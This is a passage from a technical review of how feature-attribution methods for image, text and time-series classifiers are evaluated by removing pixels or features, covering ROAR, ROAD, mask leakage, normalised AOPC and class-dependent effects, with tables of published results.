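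ROAR also gives one accuracy per method and removal level, so a doctor can't use it to judge the explanation of a single scan. Retraining takes a lot of computation too. Hooker and colleagues produced 540 altered datasets, including some for a companion test that kept the top pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 runs to compare eight methods, and left out ImageNet for that reason.

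### When the mask gives away the class

A retrained network can also learn from the pattern of missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give an example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, and the evaluator blacks it out. The retrained network can still answer by detecting which side the black patch is on, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

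They use an identity from information theory to separate out the effect of the pattern, or mask. Here *x′* is the altered image, *C* is the class and *M* is the mask. The mutual information *I* is the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another, and a vertical bar means "when we already know".

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side is the class information in the altered image, which limits the accuracy of any retrained network. Only the first term on the right concerns the pixels that remain. The second is the class information in the mask, and the third is the part of that information that isn't recoverable from the altered image.

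In the left-or-right task, the class is worth one bit. If the background is plain, the remaining pixels contain nothing useful.

| Replacement | Remaining pixels | Mask | Hidden part of mask | Total in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Undetectable filling | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

The leak can be large in real data. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks from CIFAR-10 images, without the pixel values. It reached nearly 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

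Their remedy is noisy linear imputation, which makes the replaced pixels harder to spot. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal neighbours. Where neighbours are missing too, the averages form a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. They then add a little random noise to hide the regularity of the averages.

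The comparison covered eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, all based on Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation. The table gives Spearman's ρ between the rankings that different versions of the test produced.

| Rankings compared | Fixed replacement | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
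| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

For example, with the fixed replacement and retraining, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients came last of four variants under MoRF removal and first under LeRF removal. With the new replacement, it came first under both.

Since retraining now made little difference to the ranking, Rong and colleagues dropped it and called the resulting method ROAD, short for remove and debias. Testing one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD, 3,903 seconds with ROAR, and 18 seconds with ordinary pixel flipping using a fixed value. ROAD is in effect ordinary pixel flipping with a better replacement, so it also tests the original network rather than a retrained one.

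Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage through the mask may have caused much of the earlier disagreement, but it can't be the whole explanation. Agreement between MoRF and LeRF rose just as much without retraining, and a network that never trained on masked images couldn't have learned which masks go with which class. The new replacement probably also helped by producing images that were less strange.

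### Blurred attributions get better scores

The mask's shape can affect the score even when it reveals nothing about the class. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing 90% of each bird photograph, neither of which used a model to choose the pixels. A retrained network was 62.0% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but 5.3% accurate when they formed one random rectangle of the same area. A network can reconstruct much more from scattered pixels than from the narrow strip left by the rectangle.

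This casts doubt on the strong results of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels spread across the image. Some of the two methods' advantage may come from removing neighboring pixels together, whether or not the network relied on the objects.

Song and colleagues also blurred existing attributions before running the test. Blurring uses neither the image nor the network, so it can't add information about how the network decides. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels. ROAD did not solve the problem, as blurring improved its scores in 78 of 81 comparisons. Among unblurred maps, the smoothness of the mask accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy.

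The blurring result alone doesn't prove that the benchmark is biased, because blurring could improve the ranking if neighbouring pixels have similar importance. Smoothing a noisy recording can likewise make it more accurate without adding information. The comparison of random pixels with a random rectangle is better evidence of bias, because neither ranking depends on a model. Song and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of smoothness alongside the scores.

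### Training on masked images

A cheaper approach than ROAR is to train one network to cope with missing pixels and use it to test every method. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, trained ResNet-50 networks in eight ways, using every combination of three changes:

- masked images, altered much as a faithfulness test would alter them;
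- adversarial images;
- focal loss, a training objective that gives less weight to easy examples, so that the network becomes less overconfident.

They scored twelve attribution methods with eight faithfulness metrics on five image datasets (birds, cars, aircraft, the bowel and human embryos). For each network, they computed Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how consistent the ranking of methods is across images. The table gives the average change in alpha compared with ordinary training. Class activation methods, such as GradCAM, build a coarse map from the network's last layers, while perturbation methods, such as RISE, alter the input and record the effect.

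| Added to training | All twelve methods | Class activation | Gradient-based | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked images | +0.061 | +0.025 | +0.003 | +0.090 |
| Adversarial images | −0.013 | +0.048 | +0.039 | −0.008 |
| Focal loss | +0.032 | +0.015 | +0.020 | +0.019 |
| Masked images, focal loss | +0.067 | +0.016 | +0.004 | +0.111 |
| Adversarial images, focal loss | −0.008 | +0.072 | +0.046 | −0.013 |
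| Masked and adversarial images | +0.048 | +0.038 | +0.052 | +0.052 |
| All three | +0.083 | +0.062 | +0.053 | +0.064 |

The average gains are modest, but individual changes are large in both directions. On the car photographs, training on masked images with focal loss raised alpha from 0.071 to 0.360 for a metric that hides the most relevant regions. It lowered alpha from 0.606 to 0.496 for a metric that hides the least relevant regions, and from 0.527 to 0.419 for one that unblurs the image one patch at a time.

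The Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of images an evaluator would need for an average ranking with a reliability of 0.9. The rise in alpha from 0.071 to 0.360 cuts that number from about 118 to 16, while the fall from 0.527 to 0.419 raises it from about 8 to 12. The training helped most where the metric was least reliable, and a few more images would make up for the losses.

Gomez and Mouchère report that all the changes for masked images with focal loss were statistically significant, but this means little because they resampled their images 5,000 times and treated the 5,000 resulting alphas as separate observations. With that many observations, even a trivial difference passes the test. Training several networks each way would show how much alpha varies by chance.

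They also calculated the smallest share of the benchmark's images that an evaluator could use and still have a 95% chance of finding the same winner. The table gives these shares.

| Methods compared | Ordinary training | Masked images, focal loss | Adversarial images, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation | 47.3% | 28.5% | 60.1% |
| Gradient-based | 25.8% | 22.7% | 34.1% |
| Perturbation | 70.0% | 75.6% | 54.8% |
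| One of each kind | 81.1% | 75.5% | 77.1% |

The two measures of reliability don't always agree. For perturbation methods, retraining on masked images with focal loss raised alpha the most, but the benchmark then needed more images to identify the best method than it did before retraining. Retraining on adversarial images with focal loss lowered alpha slightly, but the benchmark then needed the fewest images. The measures can disagree because alpha depends on the whole ranking, while the number of images needed depends mainly on how often the best method outscores the second-best.

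The more robust networks were sometimes less accurate on ordinary images. On birds, training on masked images with focal loss lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 76.6% to 73.9% but raised accuracy on masked images from 44.1% to 58.1%. This training also takes longer. With both masked and adversarial images, the network processes four batches per step instead of one, and computing the adversarial changes takes extra time.

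### Random masks and a limit on removal

Gomez and Mouchère made their training masks from a rough saliency map, so the masks could still contain information about the class. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid this by fine-tuning a copy of the trained network on inputs with up to 10% of the features missing at random. This takes one round of training, however many attribution methods the evaluator compares. Testing two methods took 4,026 seconds in total, against 7,378 for ROAR.

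The test then stays within the range that the copy has seen. If an attribution marks the top *s* of *n* features as important, the evaluator doesn't remove all of them but a random selection of

$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta n)$$

features, where *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.1 by default. In an image of 1,000 pixels, this means 50 of the top 100 pixels. For the top 600 it would mean 300, but the limit brings that down to 100. The evaluator repeats the random selection 50 times, averages the drop in accuracy, and does the same for the features outside the top *s*.

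To test the metric on attributions with a known correct order, Zheng and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of random noise, from none to 100%, into one attribution, assuming that more noise makes it worse. The table gives Spearman's ρ between the correct order and the order obtained by removing top-ranked pixels, with the sign set so that 1 means the orders match and −1 means they are reversed. R-Fidelity, an earlier method, uses the same partial random removal but without fine-tuning or the limit.

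| Dataset and attribution | Ordinary removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity scored best or tied for best throughout, though 0.26 is a poor score for a task as easy as detecting added noise. R-Fidelity was already perfect in three of the five rows, so partial random removal was enough there and fine-tuning added nothing. When Zheng and colleagues removed low-ranked pixels instead, all four metrics scored perfectly in every row.

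ROAR ranked the noisy versions of GradCAM and LayerCAM above the clean ones. If ROAR favored smooth masks, we would expect the opposite. Leakage could explain this ranking, since a compact mask may reveal the class and noise would hide the mask's shape. If so, the shape of a mask can either raise or lower its ROAR score.

Fine-tuning helps more when hiding inputs greatly reduces the original network's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, hiding 10% of the pixels lowered a ResNet's accuracy from 73.2% to 41.8%, but a fine-tuned ResNet still reached 73.0% with pixels hidden. Text classifiers lost much less accuracy, and ordinary removal without fine-tuning already ranked the noisy attributions almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues recommend measuring the drop in accuracy first and using ordinary removal if the drop is small.

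### Is it still the same model?

A fine-tuned network can make nearly the same predictions as the original while using different features. Suppose the model that uses only Celsius predicts a quantity proportional to temperature, and that both columns are standardised, so their values are identical. We fine-tune it while independently setting each column to zero 10% of the time. To minimise the squared error, the model should now give each column a weight of 1/1.9 = 0.53. The table gives its output for a day with a standardised temperature of 1.

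| Model | Weights | Both columns | Without Celsius | Without Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.53 and 0.53 | 1.05 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The two models differ by only 5% on complete data. But testing the original model shows that Celsius should rank first, while testing the fine-tuned one gives both rankings the same score. The scores are more consistent after fine-tuning because they no longer reflect what the original model did.

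Photographs contain many such duplicates, so this could easily happen in real networks, and there is little evidence that it doesn't. Zheng and colleagues show that GradCAM highlights similar regions before and after fine-tuning, but only in example pictures, and GradCAM maps are too coarse to show which pixels the network uses. They also found that with a larger *β*, the fine-tuned network's predictions matched the original's less often. This is hard to interpret, because the original is often wrong on masked images, so a more robust network has to give different predictions.

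A proper check would compute attributions for both networks and correlate their feature rankings image by image. It would also need a third network, fine-tuned for just as long without masks, to show how much attributions change through further training alone. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) partly does this by comparing individual channels of the original and fine-tuned networks. Its training is also milder, because it divides each image into 16 patches and never deletes more than one, in training or in testing.

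Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the original network unchanged and correct only its output. They were concerned with a systematic error in which masking pushes predictions towards one class. In one brain scan, hiding irrelevant regions changed the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Their method, MCal, applies a linear correction to the network's raw class scores *z*:

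$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

They choose *W* and *b* so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the network's prediction for the complete input. With two classes, this means fitting only six numbers, and any minimum of the training objective is global. The results on medical images, text and tables were competitive with those from retraining.

The correction doesn't change the network, so the extracted features stay the same. But it trains the output to stay the same when features are missing, including important ones. Sridhar and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected model did better on a test of whether the top features alone preserve the prediction. Some of that improvement follows from the training objective, which was to preserve predictions when features are masked.

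If the model in use was trained on masked inputs from the start, there is no question of which model is under test. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this with RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. The paper keeps hiding words while fine-tuning the model for each task, and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes such training in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of removing features, and the model must have trained on inputs with those features removed. By that definition, no flipping test can establish faithfulness for a model trained only on complete inputs. That is a strict standard, since people also want explanations of models already in use that they can't retrain.

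## Can scores be compared between models, classes and inputs?

Comparing raw scores between models, classes or inputs is usually a mistake, because the best and worst scores any attribution could get depend on the model and the input. A near-perfect score for one model may be poor for another, even if the evaluator uses the same replacement value for both and retrains neither.

### All four features or any one

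Suppose two models each take four features and output 1 when all four are present. The first model's output drops to 0 when any feature is removed, while the second's stays at 1 until all four are removed.

| Model | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|
| Needs all four | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 |
| Needs any one | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 |

These outputs are the same for all 24 orderings of the features, so no attribution can score better than another on either model. Yet the areas for the two models differ by 0.75. With MoRF removal, where a low area is good, the attributions would seem excellent for the model that needs all four features and terrible for the other model. LeRF removal would reverse these ratings.

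Ordinary text contains both patterns. A hostile review may repeat its verdict in several sentences, so a classifier can still label it hostile after any one of them is removed. Removing either word from "not bad" changes the phrase's meaning.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a version of AOPC that corrects for the model's original confidence. This correction would change nothing here, because both models start with an output of 1.

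### The same score on four models

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found eleven studies that had compared AOPC scores across models. To show why this is risky, they built four small models with four features each. Two are additive. The other two give 0.7 for one pair of features and 0.3 for another pair. One of these models needs only one feature of a pair to give that value, and the other needs both.

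In research on language models, the AOPC under MoRF removal goes by the name of comprehensiveness, and higher is better. Under LeRF removal its name is sufficiency, and lower is better. The highest and lowest AOPC that any ordering can reach are therefore the best possible scores on the two measures. The table gives these limits for an input with all four features present, together with the average over all 24 orderings. (Edin and colleagues leave the starting point out of the average drop, so their values are slightly higher than those from the 2015 formula.)

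| Model | Lowest AOPC | Average ordering | Highest AOPC | Average ordering, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Additive: 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| One feature per pair is enough | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Needs both features of a pair | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 | 0.67 |

Under MoRF removal, an AOPC of 0.6 is the best possible score for the model that needs only one feature of each pair. For the additive models, it is slightly worse than a random ordering would get on average. For the model that needs both features of a pair, every ordering scores above 0.6.

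Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score by its limits:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\mathrm{lowest}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\mathrm{highest}}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\mathrm{lowest}}}$$

The paper's printed equation subtracts the highest AOPC in the numerator, which would put every score between −1 and 0. The paper's algorithm uses the version above, which gives scores from 0 to 1. A correct ranking gets a normalised comprehensiveness of 1 for either additive model, even though their raw scores are 0.75 and 0.90.

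However, a random ordering's normalised score still varies between models. As the last column shows, a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.5 is better than chance when one feature per pair is enough and worse than chance when the model needs both. Evaluators who compare models this way should also report the normalised score of a random ordering for each model.

A single ranking also cannot always reach both limits. When one feature per pair is enough, any ranking with the best possible sufficiency (0.325) has a comprehensiveness of at most 0.425, below the limit of 0.60.

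### Finding the limits

The exact version of the method considers every ordering of the features, and twelve features have 479,001,600 orderings. But the model's output depends only on which features are missing, not on the order in which they were removed. An evaluator can therefore run the model once on each of the 4,096 subsets, store the outputs, and build the best and worst orderings from them. With 20 features this takes about a million runs, so it is still impractical for a paragraph of text.

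For longer inputs, Edin and colleagues use beam search, following *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022). The search builds orderings one feature at a time. At each step, it extends each of the *B* best partial orderings with each remaining feature in turn, then keeps the best *B* results. A second search keeps the worst *B* to find the other limit.

Computing one AOPC score for an input with *N* features takes *N* runs of the model, while beam search takes about *BN*². With *B* = 5 and the language model BERT on one A100 graphics processor, the search took about a minute for an input of 100 features and about ten minutes for one of 512 word pieces. The evaluator needs to run the search only once per model and dataset, because the limits it finds apply to every attribution method.

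Edin and colleagues chose *B* by doubling it until the limits stopped changing. A *B* of 5 was enough for four of their five datasets, but AG-News, a set of news articles, needed 1,000. They suspect that models trained on AG-News change their output only when several words are removed together, which a narrow search would miss. If beam search misses the true best or worst ordering, the range it finds is too narrow. An attribution can then get a normalised score above 1 or below 0, which is a useful sign that *B* is too small.

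Zhou and Shah ask why anyone should use an attribution method such as LIME when a search can find rankings that score better. One answer is that the best-scoring ranking may not be the most faithful, because a search can exploit a model's odd reactions to unnatural inputs. Cai and colleagues cite work in which the removal order optimised to change the prediction most no longer reflected the model's behaviour. A normalised score of 0.6 therefore means that a ranking is 60% of the way from the worst score to the best, not that it is 60% faithful.

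### Rankings of models and rankings of methods

Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models and eight attribution methods on five text datasets. They removed a word by replacing it with the mask token, which was already part of most of these models' training. On 339 short Yelp reviews, the upper limit of AOPC was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A raw AOPC of 0.25 would therefore be nearly perfect for the RoBERTa model but mediocre for the BERT model.

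The table, which covers longer texts, gives Kendall's τ between the rankings from raw and normalised scores. A τ of 1 means that normalising did not change the ranking.

| Dataset | Models, MoRF | Models, LeRF | Methods, MoRF | Methods, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (reviews) | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
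| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News (news) | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising changed the rankings of attribution methods little but sometimes changed the rankings of models a lot. On the three review datasets, it rearranged the LeRF rankings of models but left the MoRF rankings nearly intact. On SNLI, the LeRF ranking of models didn't change. The 0.25 for AG-News comes from only three models, which give three pairs to put in order for each attribution method.

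Scores still differed widely between models after normalising. On Yelp, the best attribution method, DecompX, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on film reviews but 0.44 for the RoBERTa model trained on the same reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that attribution methods rest on assumptions that fit the RoBERTa model badly. Some of the difference could also come from where a random ordering's score falls between each model's limits.

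The problem also affects studies of how changing a model alters its explanations. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to examine the effect of deleting attention layers from language models. Deleting layers can change the limits on these scores as well as the quality of the attributions, so a shift in the raw scores alone doesn't show which has changed.

### When the limits nearly coincide

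Normalising can't change which attribution method scores best on a single input, because it shifts and stretches every method's score in the same way. But it can change which method has the best average over several inputs, because it gives more weight to differences on inputs with a narrow range. In this example, higher scores are better and normalised scores are in brackets.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Average |
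|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.90 | |
| Method P | 0.50 (1.0) | 0.50 (0.5) | 0.50 (0.75) |
| Method Q | 0.42 (0.2) | 0.66 (0.7) | 0.54 (0.45) |

Q has the better raw average, but P has the better normalised average. P's lead comes entirely from a difference of 0.08 on input 1. If the limits on that input were only 0.001 apart, a raw difference of 0.001 between P and Q could give one a score of 1 and the other 0. Dividing by a very small starting uncertainty causes the same problem. If the limits coincide, as they do for the models that need all four features or any one of them, the formula becomes 0/0, and the algorithm in *Normalized AOPC* has no rule for that case.

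If every ordering gets the same score on an input, that input can't be used to tell which attribution is better, so the evaluator can leave it out and report how many such inputs there were. Alternatively, the evaluator can average the raw scores and the limits, then normalise once. P then gets (0.50 − 0.25) / (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.56 and Q gets 0.64, because each input now counts in proportion to its range.

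Real networks can have a very narrow range of possible scores. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) scored every possible ordering of the ten features in Avila, a small tabular dataset. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.191 for a trained network and 0.001 for an untrained one. Training on inputs with missing values reduced the trained network's standard deviation to about 0.08. Evaluators use this kind of training to make scores more consistent, but it also makes the network more tolerant of missing features, so one attribution can't outscore another by as much.

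The replacement value can narrow the range too. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues replaced words with the end-of-text marker. GPT-2's MoRF and LeRF scores were then similar. Edin and colleagues suggest that an end-of-text marker in the middle of a sentence quickly disrupts the model, whichever word it replaces.

### Comparing a ranking with its reverse

Eiras-Franco and colleagues propose a score that avoids division. Their quality gap estimate (QGE) takes an attribution *e*, reverses its ranking to get *e*ⁱⁿᵛ, and subtracts one score from the other:

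$$\mathrm{QGE}=q(e)-q(e^{\mathrm{inv}})$$

For feature flipping, *q* is the average height of the LeRF curve, which plots the model's output when the evaluator keeps only the top *m* features, for every *m* from none to all. Reversing the ranking gives the MoRF curve, so QGE is the gap between the average heights of the two curves. Eiras-Franco and colleagues acknowledge the similarity to the work of Blücher and colleagues, but also apply the idea to other metrics, such as how much of an attribution falls on a known object.

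They tested whether QGE shows how an attribution compares with all the alternatives for the same input. For five inputs from Avila, they computed QGE and the original score *q* for all 3,628,800 orderings. QGE and *q* put 85% of pairs in the same order (τ = 0.70). On a dataset of glass samples with nine features, τ was 0.74. They also tried subtracting the average score of random orderings from *q*, which took more than six random orderings to match QGE.

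That comparison understates how useful random orderings are. If the evaluator subtracts the same average random score from every attribution's score for an input, the order of the attributions can't change. Two attributions can swap places only if each gets its own new set of random orderings. An evaluator comparing eight methods could score six random orderings once per input and use them for all eight, which would take fewer runs than scoring eight reversed rankings.

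The pairs that QGE orders differently from *q* aren't necessarily mistakes either, because *q* covers only LeRF removal, while QGE also reflects whether the top features are necessary. In an additive model, the areas under the LeRF and MoRF curves always add up to the same total, so QGE and *q* must agree. Their disagreement on the other 15% of pairs in Avila must therefore come from interactions, including the network's response to several zeros at once.

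On larger datasets, Eiras-Franco and colleagues sampled 10,000 random rankings for each of 25 inputs. QGE raised τ by 0.21 on MNIST compared with subtracting the score of one random ordering. On ImageNet, the gain was 0.11 to 0.15 when they removed 32-by-32-pixel squares, but only 0.02 to 0.04 when they removed single pixels.

A random ordering has an expected QGE of zero on every model and input, but the maximum differs between them. The correct rankings for the two additive models of Edin and colleagues have gaps of 0.25 and 0.55, so a larger gap on one model than on another isn't evidence of a better attribution. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, calculates AOPC in MoRF, LeRF and random order, then calculates the gap from the results. The random order gives the chance level for each model, but finding the maximum still requires a search.

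### Classes that barely react

The limits can also differ between classes in the same dataset. Tomsett and colleagues saw scores differ between classes on CIFAR-10. Baer, Grau and colleagues later studied this in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025), using two networks, five attribution methods and four datasets of time series, which are measurements taken at regular intervals. They removed up to half the time points and measured the average gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves.

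They suspected that networks associate some replacement values with particular classes. Suppose a network has learned that flat stretches are typical of class 0. Replacing parts of a class 0 series with zeros then confirms the prediction, so the output stays high in both removal orders and the gap between them is near zero for any attribution. The same zeros push a class 1 series towards class 0, so a good attribution can produce a large gap.

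To penalise such differences, Baer and colleagues propose a class-adjusted score. With two classes, it is

$$\mathrm{DS}_c=\overline{\mathrm{DS}}-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1-\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0\right|$$

where DS is the gap, a bar marks an average, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. They set *α* to 1 and sampled 300 series from each class. With equal classes, the overall average lies halfway between the two class averages, so subtracting half their difference leaves the lower one. The class-adjusted score is then simply the score of the worse class, and we can also work out the score of the better class.

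The table shows this for feature occlusion, often the best attribution method tested, on the InceptionTime network with zero as the replacement value.

| Dataset | Average gap | Worse class (class-adjusted score) | Better class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.41 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.19 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.54 |

On all three datasets, one class accounted for nearly all of the apparently good average. The fourth dataset, ElectricDevices, has seven classes, and its average fell less, from 0.269 to 0.162. But when there are several classes, the penalty averages the differences over all pairs of classes, so it can hide a single unusual class. If six classes had a gap of 0.3 and the seventh had a gap of 0, the class-adjusted score would still be 0.21.

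The choice of replacement value can affect how good attributions look for each class. On Wafer, replacing time points with random noise instead of zeros lowered the average gap for the same attributions from 0.278 to −0.204. With noise, the class averages were about 0.01 and −0.42. With zeros, the attributions would look excellent for one class and uninformative for the other, but with noise they would look uninformative for one class and seriously wrong for the other.

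Class sizes also affect the average score. In the Wafer test set, 89% of the series belong to one class. With zeros as the replacement, equally good attributions would get an average score of about 0.48 over the whole test set if the common class were the one that reacts, but about 0.07 if it were the rare class.

The class-adjusted score is a useful warning, but it treats every difference between classes as a fault of the attribution. If switching features to the replacement value barely changes the model's output for a class, whatever the removal order, even a perfect attribution will get a low score. Reporting each class separately, with its own upper and lower limits, would help distinguish this case from one where the attributions are worse for that class.

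### Flipping scores and known answers

The follow-up *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) used artificial series so that the relevant time points were known. Each series had 150 points of random noise, with a level shift, pulse, sine wave or trend added at a random position. Both classes in a dataset had the same kind of pattern, but it was either twice as strong or twice as long in class 1 as in class 0. The four patterns and two kinds of difference gave eight datasets.

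Each attribution received two scores. One was the gap between its LeRF and MoRF curves, and the other was how well it picked out the points containing the pattern, adjusted for the pattern's length. Simple differences in the pattern's strength or length were enough to make both scores differ between the two classes.

The two measures usually differed on which class had the better attributions. Class 1 scored better against the known locations in seven of the eight datasets, while class 0 scored better on feature flipping in six. One example applied feature occlusion to a ResNet trained on sine waves of different strengths, and replaced removed points with zero.

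| Measure | Class 0 (weak wave) | Class 1 (strong wave) |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the known location | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Gap between flipping curves | 0.56 | 0.23 |

The measures also agreed poorly on individual series within a class. Spearman's ρ between them ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across the datasets and classes.

This is good evidence against using a flipping score to judge whether an attribution has found the relevant part of the data. It is weaker evidence that flipping measures faithfulness poorly, because knowing where the pattern is doesn't reveal which parts of it the network uses. For example, Baer and colleagues acknowledge that a network may detect a level shift from the jump at its edges. A faithful attribution would then mark only a few points at the edges and score low against the known location because it misses the rest of the shift.

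## Why do some attribution methods score well on one model and badly on another?

Some attribution maps mark scattered pixels and others mark solid regions, and only some give negative scores. Networks react differently when the marked pixels are removed, so a method's rank can change from one model to another for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness. The ranking also depends on how closely a method resembles the test and how well the method's settings suit the model.

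Møller and colleagues tested nine methods on four classifiers using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better. The vision transformer (ViT) and ConvNeXt both first cut the image into small patches.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ConvNeXt | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.395 | 0.468 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
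| Information bottleneck | 0.531 | 0.522 | 0.311 | – | 0.455 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.304 | 0.440 | 0.443 | 0.423 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.253 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.502 | 0.321 | 0.254 | 0.390 |
| Smooth Pixel Mask | 0.436 | 0.474 | 0.251 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.456 | 0.374 |
| GradSHAP | 0.389 | 0.310 | 0.311 | 0.362 | 0.343 |
| Gradient | 0.396 | 0.296 | 0.158 | 0.325 | 0.294 |

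RISE ranked first on VGG16 but seventh on ConvNeXt, and Integrated Gradients ranked sixth on VGG16 but second on ViT. For the eight methods tested on all four networks, Spearman's ρ between the rankings is 0.67 for ConvNeXt and ViT, 0 for VGG16 and ConvNeXt, and −0.17 for VGG16 and ViT. Eight methods are too few for precise correlations, but similar methods seem to score well on ConvNeXt and ViT, the two networks that use patches.

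### Scattered pixels and solid patches

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* shows how much the pattern of removed pixels matters. With VGG-16 on ImageNet, removing pixels at random lowered the class score faster than removing the pixels that GradCAM ranked highest, though the difference shrank as more pixels were removed.

The same study compared six attribution methods, replacing pixels with either zeros or random noise. The plain gradient, deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation always did better than the other three, which included GradCAM. The three better methods mark isolated pixels, like those removed at random, while the other three mark adjacent pixels.

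An isolated black pixel creates an edge on all four sides, whereas a solid patch creates edges only around its border. Removing 9,000 pixels from a 224-by-224 image creates about 380 pixel-lengths of new edge if the pixels form one square, but about 29,500, nearly 80 times as many, if they are chosen at random.

The study then tried to separate the effect of the removed pixels' scatter from the effect of their location. It removed the *N* pixels that GradCAM ranked highest in random order, with *N* between 15,000 and 30,000. This scored better than both ordinary GradCAM removal and random removal across the whole image. GradCAM's highest-ranked pixels therefore covered a region that the network relied on, and ordinary GradCAM removal probably scored worse than random removal because it removed that region in solid blocks.

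The advantage over ordinary GradCAM removal was largest when about half of the *N* pixels had been removed. The two procedures give the same image before any pixels are removed and after all *N* are, so the largest difference had to fall somewhere in between. A peak near the halfway point therefore doesn't mean that scatter and location matter equally.

Retraining reverses the effect of scatter. Song and colleagues found that a retrained network performs far better with scattered gaps than with one solid gap, even before counting any information leaked by the mask's shape. The same scattered map can therefore score well in ordinary pixel flipping and badly in ROAR.

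Møller and colleagues suggest that smooth maps score well on VGG16 and ResNet-50 but not on networks that use patches. The results for RISE fit this explanation. Grad-CAM++ fits it less well, because its maps are also smooth and it came fourth on ConvNeXt. A more direct check would be to blur the Integrated Gradients maps and repeat the test on all four networks.

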